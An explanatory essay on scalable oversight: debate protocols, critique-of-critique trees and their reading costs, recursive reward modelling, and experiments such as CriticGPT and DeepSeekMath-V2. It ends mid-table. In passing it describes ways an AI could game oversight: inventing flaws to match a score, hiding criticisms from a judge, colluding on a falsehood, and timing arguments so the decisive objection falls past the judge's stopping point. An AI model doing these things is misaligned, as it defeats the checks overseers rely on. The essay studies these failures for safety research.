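# The exponential cost of checking AI answers with critiques, and how debate protocols try to shift it to the AI

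## Why a critique needs its own critique, and how fast the tree grows

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to check AI work that people cannot judge unaided. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for high ratings. That stops working once the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers, Leike (2023) proposed using AI to help with the rating. A person who would never find a subtle bug in a large code base can often confirm it if another model points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail.

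The model that reports the bug can be wrong too. Leike used the same example to point out that sometimes the only proof of a bug is a complicated test case, which can have bugs of its own, so the rater now needs help with the test case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the general point that answers have flaws, alleged flaws have flaws, and so on. Someone who follows every objection and every reply has to read a number of statements that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Much of the theory of AI debate is an attempt to spare the person that reading, usually by giving the AIs more to do.

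### One critique does not settle it

The judge is the person, or the weaker model standing in for one, who decides whether to accept an answer. A critique is a statement that alleges a flaw in an answer or in another critique. The judge has no independent way of knowing whether the flaw is real.

Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives an example in which someone finds a $100 bill and asks two AIs what to do with it. One recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move soon and that the next landlord might not allow pets. The first AI replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten in that case. The objection is still true, but it now carries little weight. The reply might be false, though, because nobody has asked Sally. A judge would reject the kitten after hearing the objection and buy it after hearing the reply, but the judge would have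 no reason at either point to think that the next statement wouldn't change the decision.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) gives some figures on how often real critiques go wrong like this. In its system, AI critics read a scientific paper and look for limitations that its authors did not admit, while an AI advocate answers each criticism and forces the critic to revise or withdraw it. The researchers hand-sorted 100 criticisms that had survived this process but had not been matched to anything in their reference list of limitations. Thirteen were plainly wrong: some cited numbers that were not in the paper, and others complained of missing comparisons that were in its supplementary tables. Twenty repeated something the paper had already conceded, 40 were narrower versions of a limitation on the list, and 27 were plausible points that the list lacked. The researchers were grading their own system,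 so the split between "plausible" and "wrong" may be generous. Even so, a judge given one of these criticisms would have to read further to learn which kind it was.

Training a better critic does not obviously help. Demski points out that an AI trained to argue against proposals would learn to produce clever arguments against almost anything, because its training includes no record of which objections are valid. To get around this, he assumes that every bad argument has a flaw that can be explained in a way a person can follow. The same assumption applies to the explanation, and to any objection to the explanation. Some researchers have built this recursion by having critics critique other critiques, as in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025).

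### Counting the statements

The argument tree is the set of all possible lines of objection and reply that start from one answer. Its branching factor, b, is the number of statements directly below each point, and its depth, d, is the number of layers below the answer. The first layer holds b statements, the second b², and the last b^d.

Take a branching factor of 5 and a depth of 6, so that every line contains three objections and three replies. Five is a reasonable guess for the first layer at least. The benchmark behind *Tree-of-Concerns* covers 414 papers and lists on average 4.6 limitations per paper that the authors had not acknowledged, with a range from 2 to 14, and it holds only those that a reviewer or a later paper happened to write down. At two minutes per statement the reading comes to this:

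| Layer | Kind of statement | Whole tree | One good reply per objection | One line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | objections | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | replies | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | objections | 125 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | replies | 625 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | objections | 3,125 | 125 | 1 |
| 6 | replies | 15,625 | 125 | 1 |
| Total | | 19,530 | 310 | 6 |
| Reading time | | 651 hours | about 10 hours | 12 minutes |

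The whole tree for a single answer has 15,625 end points and takes about sixteen working weeks to read. The last layer takes up four fifths of that time. A seventh layer would add 78,125 statements and about 2,600 hours of reading.

Reading a single line from top to bottom takes twelve minutes, but on its own it proves very little, because the judge does not know what the other 15,624 lines contain. Irving and colleagues describe the whole tree as the reason an answer is correct. Their debate game is based on the idea that a single line is evidence about the tree only when strong opponents have chosen it.

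The count is also valid only if the judge can assess the statements at the bottom of the tree. If every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, the tree has no natural last layer and whoever speaks last wins. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Demski's essay that in this case no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski granted this for sufficiently clever debaters, who he still assumed could find a reply to any claim, but he hoped that dishonest replies would be much harder to find than honest ones. A depth of 6 therefore rests on the empirical assumption that after six statements, further argument no longer changes a careful judge's mind.

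### Good replies halve the exponent

Reading all 19,530 statements is wasteful, because many of the replies are bad and aren't needed to defend the answer. The defender only has to show that each objection has one reply that works, even if the other four are weak.

Logicians write this as an alternation of "for every" and "there is": for every objection there is a reply such that, for every objection to that reply, there is a further reply, and so on until the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues use the same form when they compare debate with problems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs:

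∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here q is the question, x₀ the answer, x₁ an objection, x₂ a reply, and H the judge's verdict after hearing them all. Each "there is" requires reading one statement, and each "for every" requires reading five.

The five objections in the first layer therefore need five replies. Those replies face 25 objections, which need 25 replies, and those face 125 objections, which need 125 replies. That makes 310 statements on 125 lines, or a little over ten hours. Rejecting a bad answer takes about as much work. The critic needs only one good objection at each turn but has to beat all five possible replies to it, so successive turns contain 1, 5, 5, 25, 25 and 125 statements, a total of 186, again on 125 lines.

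So good replies reduce the number of end points from b^d to b^(d/2), or from 15,625 to 125 in the six-layer tree. This is a large saving, but b^(d/2) is still exponential in d. A twelve-layer tree with a perfect reply to every objection has 15,625 end points, as many as the six-layer tree had without those replies. Perfect replies remove only the defender's choices from the count, and every objection must still be included because a single unanswered one would defeat the case.

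The same arithmetic applies to chess programs. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for searching game trees, abandons a move as soon as the program finds one reply that refutes it. In the best case, which requires trying the strongest move first at every point, the program visits about b^(d/2) end positions. The exact minimum for an even depth is 2b^(d/2) − 1, or 249 in the example. This is higher than the judge's minimum because a chess program has to establish both an upper and a lower bound on a score, while the judge only has to accept or reject. If the program always tries the strongest move last, it prunes nothing and visits all b^d end positions.

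This dependence on order is a problem for the judge. Ten hours of reading is enough only if someone who knows which reply works shows it to the judge, who is assumed not to know. The AI therefore has to find the right reply, and whether it can do so with a reasonable amount of work is a separate question from how much the judge must read afterwards.

### Subclaims instead of objections

Theoretical work on debate often counts a different tree, called a decomposition tree. It splits one claim into subclaims, splits each of those again, and stops when the judge can check the pieces directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tree of depth d together with a simple rule, fixed in advance, that computes the truth of a claim from the truth of its q subclaims, such as "true if all of them are true" or "true if most of them are true". One question to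 the judge settles each piece at the bottom. Theory papers call the judge an oracle and such a question a query, and checking every piece takes q^d queries. The claims higher up need no queries, since the rule works out their values.

The two trees have the same shape, but each statement in an argument tree attacks the one above it, while the subclaims in a decomposition tree support the claim above them. A statement in an argument tree therefore holds when all the statements directly below it fail. In a decomposition tree, suppose that a claim is true only if all its subclaims are true. Then there are no alternating "for every" and "there is" steps to halve the exponent, so the judge must look at all q^d pieces to confirm the claim by checking alone. One false piece is enough to refute it, if anybody can find it.

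The choice of tree also affects whether its width or its depth is large. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best holiday destination, for a person who can compare any two places. The tree of arguments is wide and shallow, because the answer names one place and an objection names another as better. With 1,024 candidates, the first layer has 1,023 possible objections, and there is hardly any depth beyond it. A tree of subquestions small enough for the person to answer has to narrow the candidates in stages, and halving 1,024 candidates until one remains takes ten layers.

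One can partly translate between the two kinds of tree. In the discussion under Demski's essay, Shah built a decomposition tree out of objections by adding the subquestion "what is the best objection to this?" at each point. This works only if the person takes the answer to that subquestion on trust, and whether they can do so is in doubt when the critic may be dishonest. Demski did not accept that an assumption about objections yields decompositions in general. It seems safest to treat the two kinds of tree separately and to check, for any protocol, which kind its workload refers to.

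### Exponential in what?

Papers on debate sometimes call the cost of exhaustive checking exponential and sometimes polynomial, and both can be right about the same tree. The number of end points, q^d, grows exponentially with the depth d, but how it grows with the size of the problem depends on how d grows with that size.

Let n be the size of the problem, for instance the number of steps in a calculation. If an argument goes through the steps one at a time, with one layer per step, then d equals n and the tree has q^n end points. Irving and colleagues observe that it is often possible to rearrange such a chain. One AI states the result at the halfway point, the dispute moves to one of the two halves, and the AI then states the result halfway through that half. A calculation of 64 steps needs six such splits. The depth is now the logarithm of n to base 2, and

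q^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ q).

For q = 2 this is n, since the 64 steps are the 64 pieces at the bottom. For q = 5 it is about n^2.32, which at n = 64 gives the 15,625 end points of the earlier example. Either way the growth is polynomial, meaning it follows a fixed power of n. Li and colleagues treat logarithmic depth as the standard setting, so the saving they claim over exhaustive search is polynomial.

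A tree can be too large to check even when its growth is polynomial, which complexity theorists formally count as efficient. If a problem has about a million steps and each layer halves it, the tree has 20 layers. With five subclaims at every point, it has 5^20 end points, or about 95 trillion. No judge could read a tree that size, and it would strain any computing budget.

### When the tree stays small

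Most everyday arguments take less than 651 hours, partly because few objections are serious. With two statements below each point instead of five, six layers hold 126 statements, which take about four hours to read. The judge can also dismiss or confirm many statements immediately. If each disputed point still draws five statements but only one of them needs further argument, the six layers hold 30 statements, and the judge finishes in an hour. If two of the five need further argument, the total rises to 315 statements. The growth therefore depends on how many statements per disputed point stay in dispute, and when that number averages below one, the argument eventually ends by itself.

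The same fact can also answer objections in many branches, so a judge who has checked it once need not check it again, provided that it means the same thing in each branch. *Tree-of-Concerns* offers related evidence, although its lower branches are more specific versions of a criticism, not replies to it. Allowing two layers of this branching instead of one raised the number of branches per paper from 5.2 to 14.8, but the share of known limitations covered by the system's ten top-ranked criticisms rose only from 36.1% to 37.4%. The agents had mostly split specific concerns into narrower or overlapping ones.

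So the useful part of a tree can be far smaller than the whole tree, but somebody has to find it. In the same experiment, the share of the system's criticisms that matched a known limitation fell from 40.3% to 22.1%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts an overly narrow criticism as a miss, but a judge would still have had more to read for almost no extra coverage. If the AI does the sorting, the judge has to trust it to discard only what doesn't matter, and a dishonest AI would use that trust to hide important criticisms.

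### Reading, computation and training

A claim that a protocol "avoids the exponential cost" can refer to how much the judge has to read, how much the AIs have to compute on one question, or how much training is needed.

So far we have counted only how much the judge reads, in statements, hours or judge queries. This depends on how much of the tree the protocol shows the judge.

The AIs' computation on one question is the work of finding the objections, the replies or the faulty subclaim, whether or not the judge ever sees that work. It can stay huge even when the judge has almost nothing to read. Li and colleagues note that an earlier protocol cuts the queries on a decomposition tree to one, but the running time is still on the order of q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases. The amounts are modest at present-day scale. Because it stops after one layer of expansion, the full *Tree-of-Concerns*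 system makes only about 45 model calls per paper and costs about $2.40, compared with $0.08 for a single careful prompt.

AIs must first be trained to pick good objections and replies, and the time spent judging even short debates adds up. If a training run needed 100,000 judged debates of six statements each, at two minutes per statement, the judges would spend 20,000 hours. Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They also point out that a trained system can answer users without a debate. Judges would then do almost all their reading during training, and users would be relying on habits the AI acquired there.

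## Checking the checker for a fixed number of layers

The simplest way to avoid reading the whole argument tree is to read only the top layers. With five statements below each point and two minutes per statement, the first two layers take an hour and the first three take a little over five hours, compared with 651 hours for all six. A judge who follows a single critique in each layer gets through two layers in four minutes. Reading time no longer grows exponentially because the designer has fixed the depth in advance. Stopping early is worthwhile only if the unread layers would rarely have changed the verdict.

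### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, a separate model learns to predict people's ratings of an AI's work, and developers train the AI to score well on the predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes repeating this procedure to reach tasks that people cannot rate unaided. People first train an agent on a task they can rate themselves. That agent helps them rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. One example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a rater too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

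Leike later explained the idea in a form with only two steps. One AI proposes a plan, x, and another names the plan's largest weakness, y. A person decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and accepts or rejects the plan on that basis. The first AI is then looking for a plan that survives every possible weakness:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) means that the person accepts plan x after considering weakness y. Checking this "for every y" would require the person to consider every weakness. In the two-step form, the second AI searches the weaknesses and the person considers only the one it names, so the verdict depends on the AI's choice. If it names the second-largest weakness and the person decides that this one is acceptable, a bad plan may pass.

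Leike, Krueger and colleagues saw two difficulties with adding layers. First, the helpers have to cover every aspect of the result, because training can push the new agent in any direction on an aspect that nobody rates. The paper suggests having another agent look for missing aspects, which adds another layer. Second, a small mistake in one agent might cause a larger one in the next. If something keeps the mistakes from growing, one can argue by induction, from each agent to its successor, that the whole chain is safe. It was an open question in 2018 whether anything does.

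### Critics that invent flaws and critics that leave them out

OpenAI researchers built the first layer of this scheme twice. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Readers found 45% of the flaws that people had planted in some summaries when they had critiques, and 27% when they did not. The critiques did not seem to make readers less careful, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections made with critiques valid, against 73% of those made without.

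The models also seemed to detect flaws that they did not put into words. Saunders and colleagues had a model choose between two summaries, once by its own estimate of whether each had flaws and once by how serious people found the critiques it wrote. The estimate led to better choices, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. On an addition task and a reading test, however, the critiques led to better choices. A model may also recognise a poor summary by its style without being able to tell what is wrong with it. Either way, a second critic has nothing to check if the first one leaves the flaw out.

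CriticGPT, a critic for computer code based on GPT-4, had the opposite problem as well. It invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than paid reviewers did. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more of these bugs than the reviewers did, even though they took a median of 50 minutes per program. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors in effect added a second layer when they edited the model's critiques before submitting them. Their edits reduced the number of false claims and left the critiques about as thorough.

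In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT.

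Neither result shows whether people with a critic reach correct verdicts more often. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an experiment that tested this by asking people to tell working programs from failing ones without running them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the outcome a "resounding maybe". McAleese and colleagues wrote that they did not know when another layer of critique would be worth adding.

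### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues tried adding those layers in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They started from the familiar observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Since a critique also has to be produced, they hypothesized that criticising a critique is easier than writing it, and that the same holds at each further level of critique.

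In this procedure, two respondents answer a question and explain their choices. A first-order critic reads both responses and decides which answer is right, and may side with one respondent, agree with both or reject both. A second-order critic reads the two responses and two first-order critiques. A third-order critic reads all of these and two second-order critiques, for a total of six statements. Everyone ends by choosing an answer, so accuracy can be compared between orders. A "critique" here therefore includes a fresh attempt at the question, not just an objection.

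People filled all the roles in the first set of experiments, which used exam questions in subjects such as English, Chinese and mathematics. They had to write out their reasoning and could not look anything up. Wen and colleagues conclude that both hypotheses held for people.

In the second set, Qwen2.5 models wrote the responses and the lower critiques, and people judged only the last layer. One of the tests was TEM4, an exam for English majors at Chinese universities. People answering alone got 34.4% right, and the smaller of the two models, with 7 billion parameters, got 52.3%. With that model, people reached 59.4% when they criticised its responses, 67.2% when they criticised its critiques, and 64.1% when they criticised its critiques of critiques. With the 72-billion-parameter model, they reached 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9% respectively.

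Most of the improvement thus came from seeing the AI's work at all, and the later orders moved accuracy up or down by a few points. In two of the six TEM4 comparisons, people did slightly worse than the AI's output from the stage before, although Wen and colleagues write that people consistently beat it. People did better on mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. At the second order, for example, they scored 70.3%, against 61.7% for the larger model's own first-order critiques, but they dropped to 65.6% at the third order.

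All the human percentages are multiples of one sixty-fourth, which suggests that each is based on 64 judgments. If so, the standard error is about six percentage points, and the difference between 61.7% and 70.3% is only five or six questions. The times are more encouraging. On TEM4 with the larger model, people took an average of 22.4 minutes to answer alone and 15.5 minutes at the second order, even though they had more to read.

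In the third set of experiments, AI models filled every role. A third-order critique depends on two responses, two first-order critiques and two second-order critiques, so it takes seven model outputs. To control for this extra effort, Wen and colleagues compare it with a majority vote among seven independent responses. Across all the questions, critiques of any order mostly failed to beat the original responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a harder subset, the questions that the model sometimes got right, but less than 70% of the time.

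| Model and test | One response | Vote of seven | First order | Second order | Third order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2 9B, MATH | 22.8 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| Gemma2 9B, GPQA | 19.7 | 16.2 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Gemma2 9B, TruthfulQA | 24.7 | 22.6 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.3 |
| Gemma2 9B, MMLU-Pro | 22.3 | 25.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma2 9B, BoolQ | 31.4 | 28.8 | 32.6 | 29.7 | 32.4 |
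| Qwen2.5 14B, MATH | 31.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GPQA | 22.1 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 25.7 | 22.4 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 34.7 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BoolQ | 26.0 | 20.4 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 28.2 |

The first critique helps in every row. The second order improves on the first in only three of the ten rows, and the third improves on the first in five. The best support for the second hypothesis comes from MATH, a set of competition problems, where scores rise steadily, but they gain little more than one point after the first critique.

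Even the advantage over the vote may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The subset consists of questions that the model usually gets wrong, and a vote among mostly wrong responses tends to confirm the common error. This gives any method that re-examines the answers some advantage over voting.

The Qwen and Gemma critics mostly passed on whatever the layer below agreed on, and could barely settle disagreements. When both input statements were right, Qwen's first-order critic answered correctly 98.4% of the time. When both were wrong, it did so 1.1% of the time, and the second- and third-order critics did so 1.6% and 1.3% of the time. Gemma's first-order critic was right in 13.6% of the cases where both inputs were wrong, but its third-order critic was right in only 2.7%. When one input was right and the other wrong, both models chose correctly about half the time at every order.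 These were small models from 2024 that had not been trained as critics, and much stronger systems exist now, so the result is only weak evidence of how well trained or stronger critics would do.

### A trained check on a trained critic

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did train a model for both jobs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted an AI to write correct mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where no program can confirm the result. They began with a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their score s:

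R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This leaves a loophole. Suppose that a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false. A verifier that gives 0 and complains about an imaginary error in step seven receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

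R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the rating that a second model, the meta-verifier, gives the critique. If none of the alleged flaws exist, R_meta is 0, which makes the whole reward 0 even when the score is right. With this reward, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the rating, so the verifier may have improved partly by learning what this particular meta-verifier rates highly.

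The researchers trained the proof writer on a similar principle. It writes a proof and then grades it. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%, so a wrong proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment is accurate and nothing if it rates the proof correct. Before this training, the model tended to approve its own proofs even when the separate verifier could easily find errors in them.

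Later the two layers replaced the mathematicians in labelling new proofs. The verifier writes n critiques of a proof. For each critique that reports a flaw, the model runs m checks, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If enough of the harshest critiques are valid, the proof gets their score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to a person or are dropped from the data set. This takes at most n + nm outputs per proof, however long an argument about the proof could have become. The pipeline did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training, and according to Shao and colleagues its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

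For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques per problem. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight critiques, and writes one revised proof per pair, for 512 new proofs. If each of these also receives 64 critiques, the round adds 32,768 critiques. The search runs for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 of its critiques. Human experts graded the best proofs and found that the system had fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in three competitions, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 critiques. For the other problems, the model could usually identify the real errors in its proofs.

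These results are the best evidence so far that two layers can be enough, because people, not the checker, gave the final grades. They also show why false alarms matter so much. If a critic wrongly objects to a sound proof 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, the proof has about a 53% chance of passing 64 critiques. At a 10% false-alarm rate, almost no sound proof would pass.

The second check covers only one kind of error, because the model is instructed to accept a critique that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Confirming a reported flaw is fairly easy, but confirming that a critic has missed nothing means searching the whole proof again. The only protection against missed flaws is therefore the number of critics. If each critic has a 5% chance of noticing a certain error, at least one of 64 independent critics will notice it about 96%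 of the time. But in the search for hard problems, one model wrote all the proofs and all the critiques, so if it cannot detect an error at all, more critiques will not help.

### What justifies stopping at two or three

Leike gives the usual argument for relying on a chain of assistants. Evaluating is easier than doing, so a person who evaluates an AI has an easier job than the AI. An assistant that helps with the evaluation also has an easier job than the AI, so the assistant is easier to evaluate. After a few steps, the job should be easy enough for the person to do alone, without another layer.

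Mathematical proofs fit this argument well. A useful critique of a proof names a step, and whether that step follows from the previous ones is a much smaller question than whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians could also rate a sample of the critiques, so the developers had some way to tell how good the last layer was. In the example of the $100 bill and the kitten, the dispute doesn't get smaller. The objection about moving house leads to a question about what a friend would do, which may be harder to answer than the question about the landlord. Programs probably lie in between. A bug is often on a single line, but McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can span many lines and may be hard to explain, and they did not test such cases.

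The depth at which a judge can safely stop therefore differs between kinds of task and has to be measured, by comparing how often people or models judge third-order critiques correctly with how often they judge second-order ones correctly. The experiments by Wen and colleagues come closest to this. When models played every part, the third order beat the second in eight of the table's ten rows, each time by less than three points, but it was no better than the first order in five of the ten. When people judged the last layer, moving from the second order to the third raised accuracy in one of the comparisons above and lowered it in the other two.

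Theory gives some reason to expect a best number of levels. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, in which the chance of success depends on the difference in skill. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, much as in recursive reward modelling. More steps make each difference smaller, but every step is another chance to fail. As an invented example, suppose one large step succeeds 60% of the time and each of three small steps succeeds 90% of the time. All three small steps would succeed about 73% of the time, more often than the large step. Six small steps at 92% each would all succeed only about as often as the large one. Because of this trade-off, Engels can calculate an optimal number of levels for a given difference in skill.

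### When the last layer is wrong

In a single chain of objections and replies, each statement holds if the next one fails, so the verdict on the last statement determines the verdict on every statement above it. If a judge hears an objection and a reply and wrongly believes the reply, the judge will wrongly reject the objection and accept the answer. An error about the last statement reaches the answer without shrinking, however many layers lie in between.

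If the judge has to reach a verdict at each of k layers, and each verdict comes out reversed with probability e, independently of the others, then the final verdict is right when the number of reversals is even. The probability of this is

(1 + (1 − 2e)^k) / 2.

With e at 10%, the judge is right 90% of the time after one layer, 82% after two and 76% after three. Three layers therefore help a judge who would be right 70% of the time without critiques, but hurt one who would be right 80% of the time. In this model, extra layers help only if the verdicts lower down are sufficiently more reliable. This is a version of Wen and colleagues' first hypothesis.

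Reading several critiques in each layer can either protect against a judge's error or make a wrong verdict more likely. If an answer has two serious flaws, a judge can wrongly dismiss one objection and still reject the answer because of the other. But if the answer is sound and the judge reads five objections, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrongly accepted, the judge will reject it 41% of the time. Letting several checkers vote on each objection reduces these errors if the checkers make different mistakes. Qwen's critics almost never recovered when both of their inputs were wrong, which suggests that copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

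So far the errors have been random, but training makes them systematic. If the last checker reliably accepts one type of bad reply, an AI that gives such replies earns more reward, and after enough training it will give them often. A checker that is right on 99% of ordinary critiques might then be given mostly the kind it gets wrong. The average ratings in *DeepSeekMath-V2* cannot rule this out. The expert grades are better evidence, because the model had trained against its checkers for several rounds by the time it was graded. But they cover only 84 problems, 24 from the competitions and 60 from a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs.

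A known stopping point also gives somebody the last word. If the judge always stops after the second layer, nobody can challenge the reply, so the buyer of the kitten never hears that nobody has asked Sally. An AI that knows where the judge stops could plan its argument so that the decisive objection would come in the next layer.

Some problems are too deep for any fixed number of layers. Leike, Krueger and colleagues compare each layer of recursive reward modelling to one more alternation of "there is" and "for every", so k layers can express questions with k alternations. Asking whether a chess opening wins within three moves takes a small, fixed number of alternations, but whether it wins at all may depend on a hundred moves by each side, and on more with larger boards. A method for such questions has to let the argument run as long as the problem requires, while the judge reads only a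 small part of it.

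## The original debate proposal, in which two AIs choose one line of argument

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the argument can have as many layers as the question needs, but the judge reads only one line of it. This cuts the reading time for the earlier six-layer tree from 651 hours to twelve minutes, but it makes the verdict depend on how well the debaters choose that line.

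Irving explained the idea's origin in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had considered training one model to answer questions, a second to explain the answers, a third to explain the explanations, and so on, but this seemed endless and inefficient. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo became very strong at the board game Go by searching through possible moves, both in training and in matches. Irving noticed that if the second model instead looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in the second's criticisms, the series of models becomes a two-player game much like Go.

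### The rules

The debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the answers and statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the developers instead tried to reward both debaters for honesty, they would have no independent way to measure it, so Alice and Bob could agree on a consistent falsehood and share the reward. In the zero-sum game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

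Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that a fast passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's confidence is a bad signal for stopping, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the fast service.

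Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient objection to Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered, but that rule would bring back the branching that the game is meant to avoid. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find it unnatural to decide a debate on one point. If Alice shows that one of Bob's two points was misleading, a judge may still side with Bob because the other point was moving.

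In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objected that a losing debater in a zero-sum game has no reason to stop, since one more misleading reply might still win. He proposed giving a debater one point for an apparently decisive refutation and taking two from the opponent, so that conceding would score better than lying and being caught. After a long exchange with Shah, he conceded that this scoring helps only under rather odd assumptions, under which debate would be in trouble anyway.

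### Why one line can stand for the tree

Bob gains nothing by holding back a good refutation. If he lets one of Alice's points stand, he has probably looked for a refutation and found none, so his silence is evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how well he searches. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a point has a refutation. If Bob would find an existing refutation 90% of the time, his silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If he would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

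The same reasoning applies to a decomposition tree. If a claim is false, at least one of its subclaims must be false, and a strong opponent can move the dispute to that subclaim. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if strong debaters follow a path chosen this way and never reach a false claim, they have shown that the whole tree is true.

Debate can be compared to a game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by DeepMind's program AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best countermove, the first can respond, and at the end of the game the novice only has to count the score. The value of the first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, and one game between strong players is evidence about that tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play once and guess which is stronger, though luck can affect the result of a single game.

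The comparison leaves out the main difficulty of judging. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that the winner is easy to identify in a game of Go or a dispute about a system of equations. But when the debate is about which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better, a misleading argument may make a lie more convincing than the correct answer.

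A single line of argument also proves little when the debaters are weak. In Irving's example, they debate whether black swans exist in a world that has exactly one. Alice says there are none and challenges Bob to produce one. Bob can win with a single statement if he is strong enough to find the swan. Otherwise he loses, although he is right. Short debates can settle large questions because Bob can choose from an enormous number of possible statements, but that also makes the right one hard to find. Developers can match the debaters' strength by having one model play both sides, but both may still be unable to find the swan.

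The judge therefore reads less, but the AIs have to search through the possible arguments. As with chess programs, the size of the search depends on how early they consider the strong moves. Strong Go players keep their search small because they have learned to ignore most bad moves. Debate similarly needs AIs that have learned to ignore most bad arguments without missing the one that matters.

### From P to PSPACE

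To measure how much a debate can settle in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm H whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question, and they give the debaters unlimited computation. They then ask which problems H can decide when both debaters argue as well as possible.

A judge working alone can decide the problems in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. With one statement from an AI, the judge can decide the problems in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, filling in a very large Sudoku grid may be hard, but checking a filled grid is easy. An objection to the AI's statement takes the judge one level higher in this series of classes, and each further statement adds another level.

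| Statements | Formula | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | H(q) | P |
| one | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
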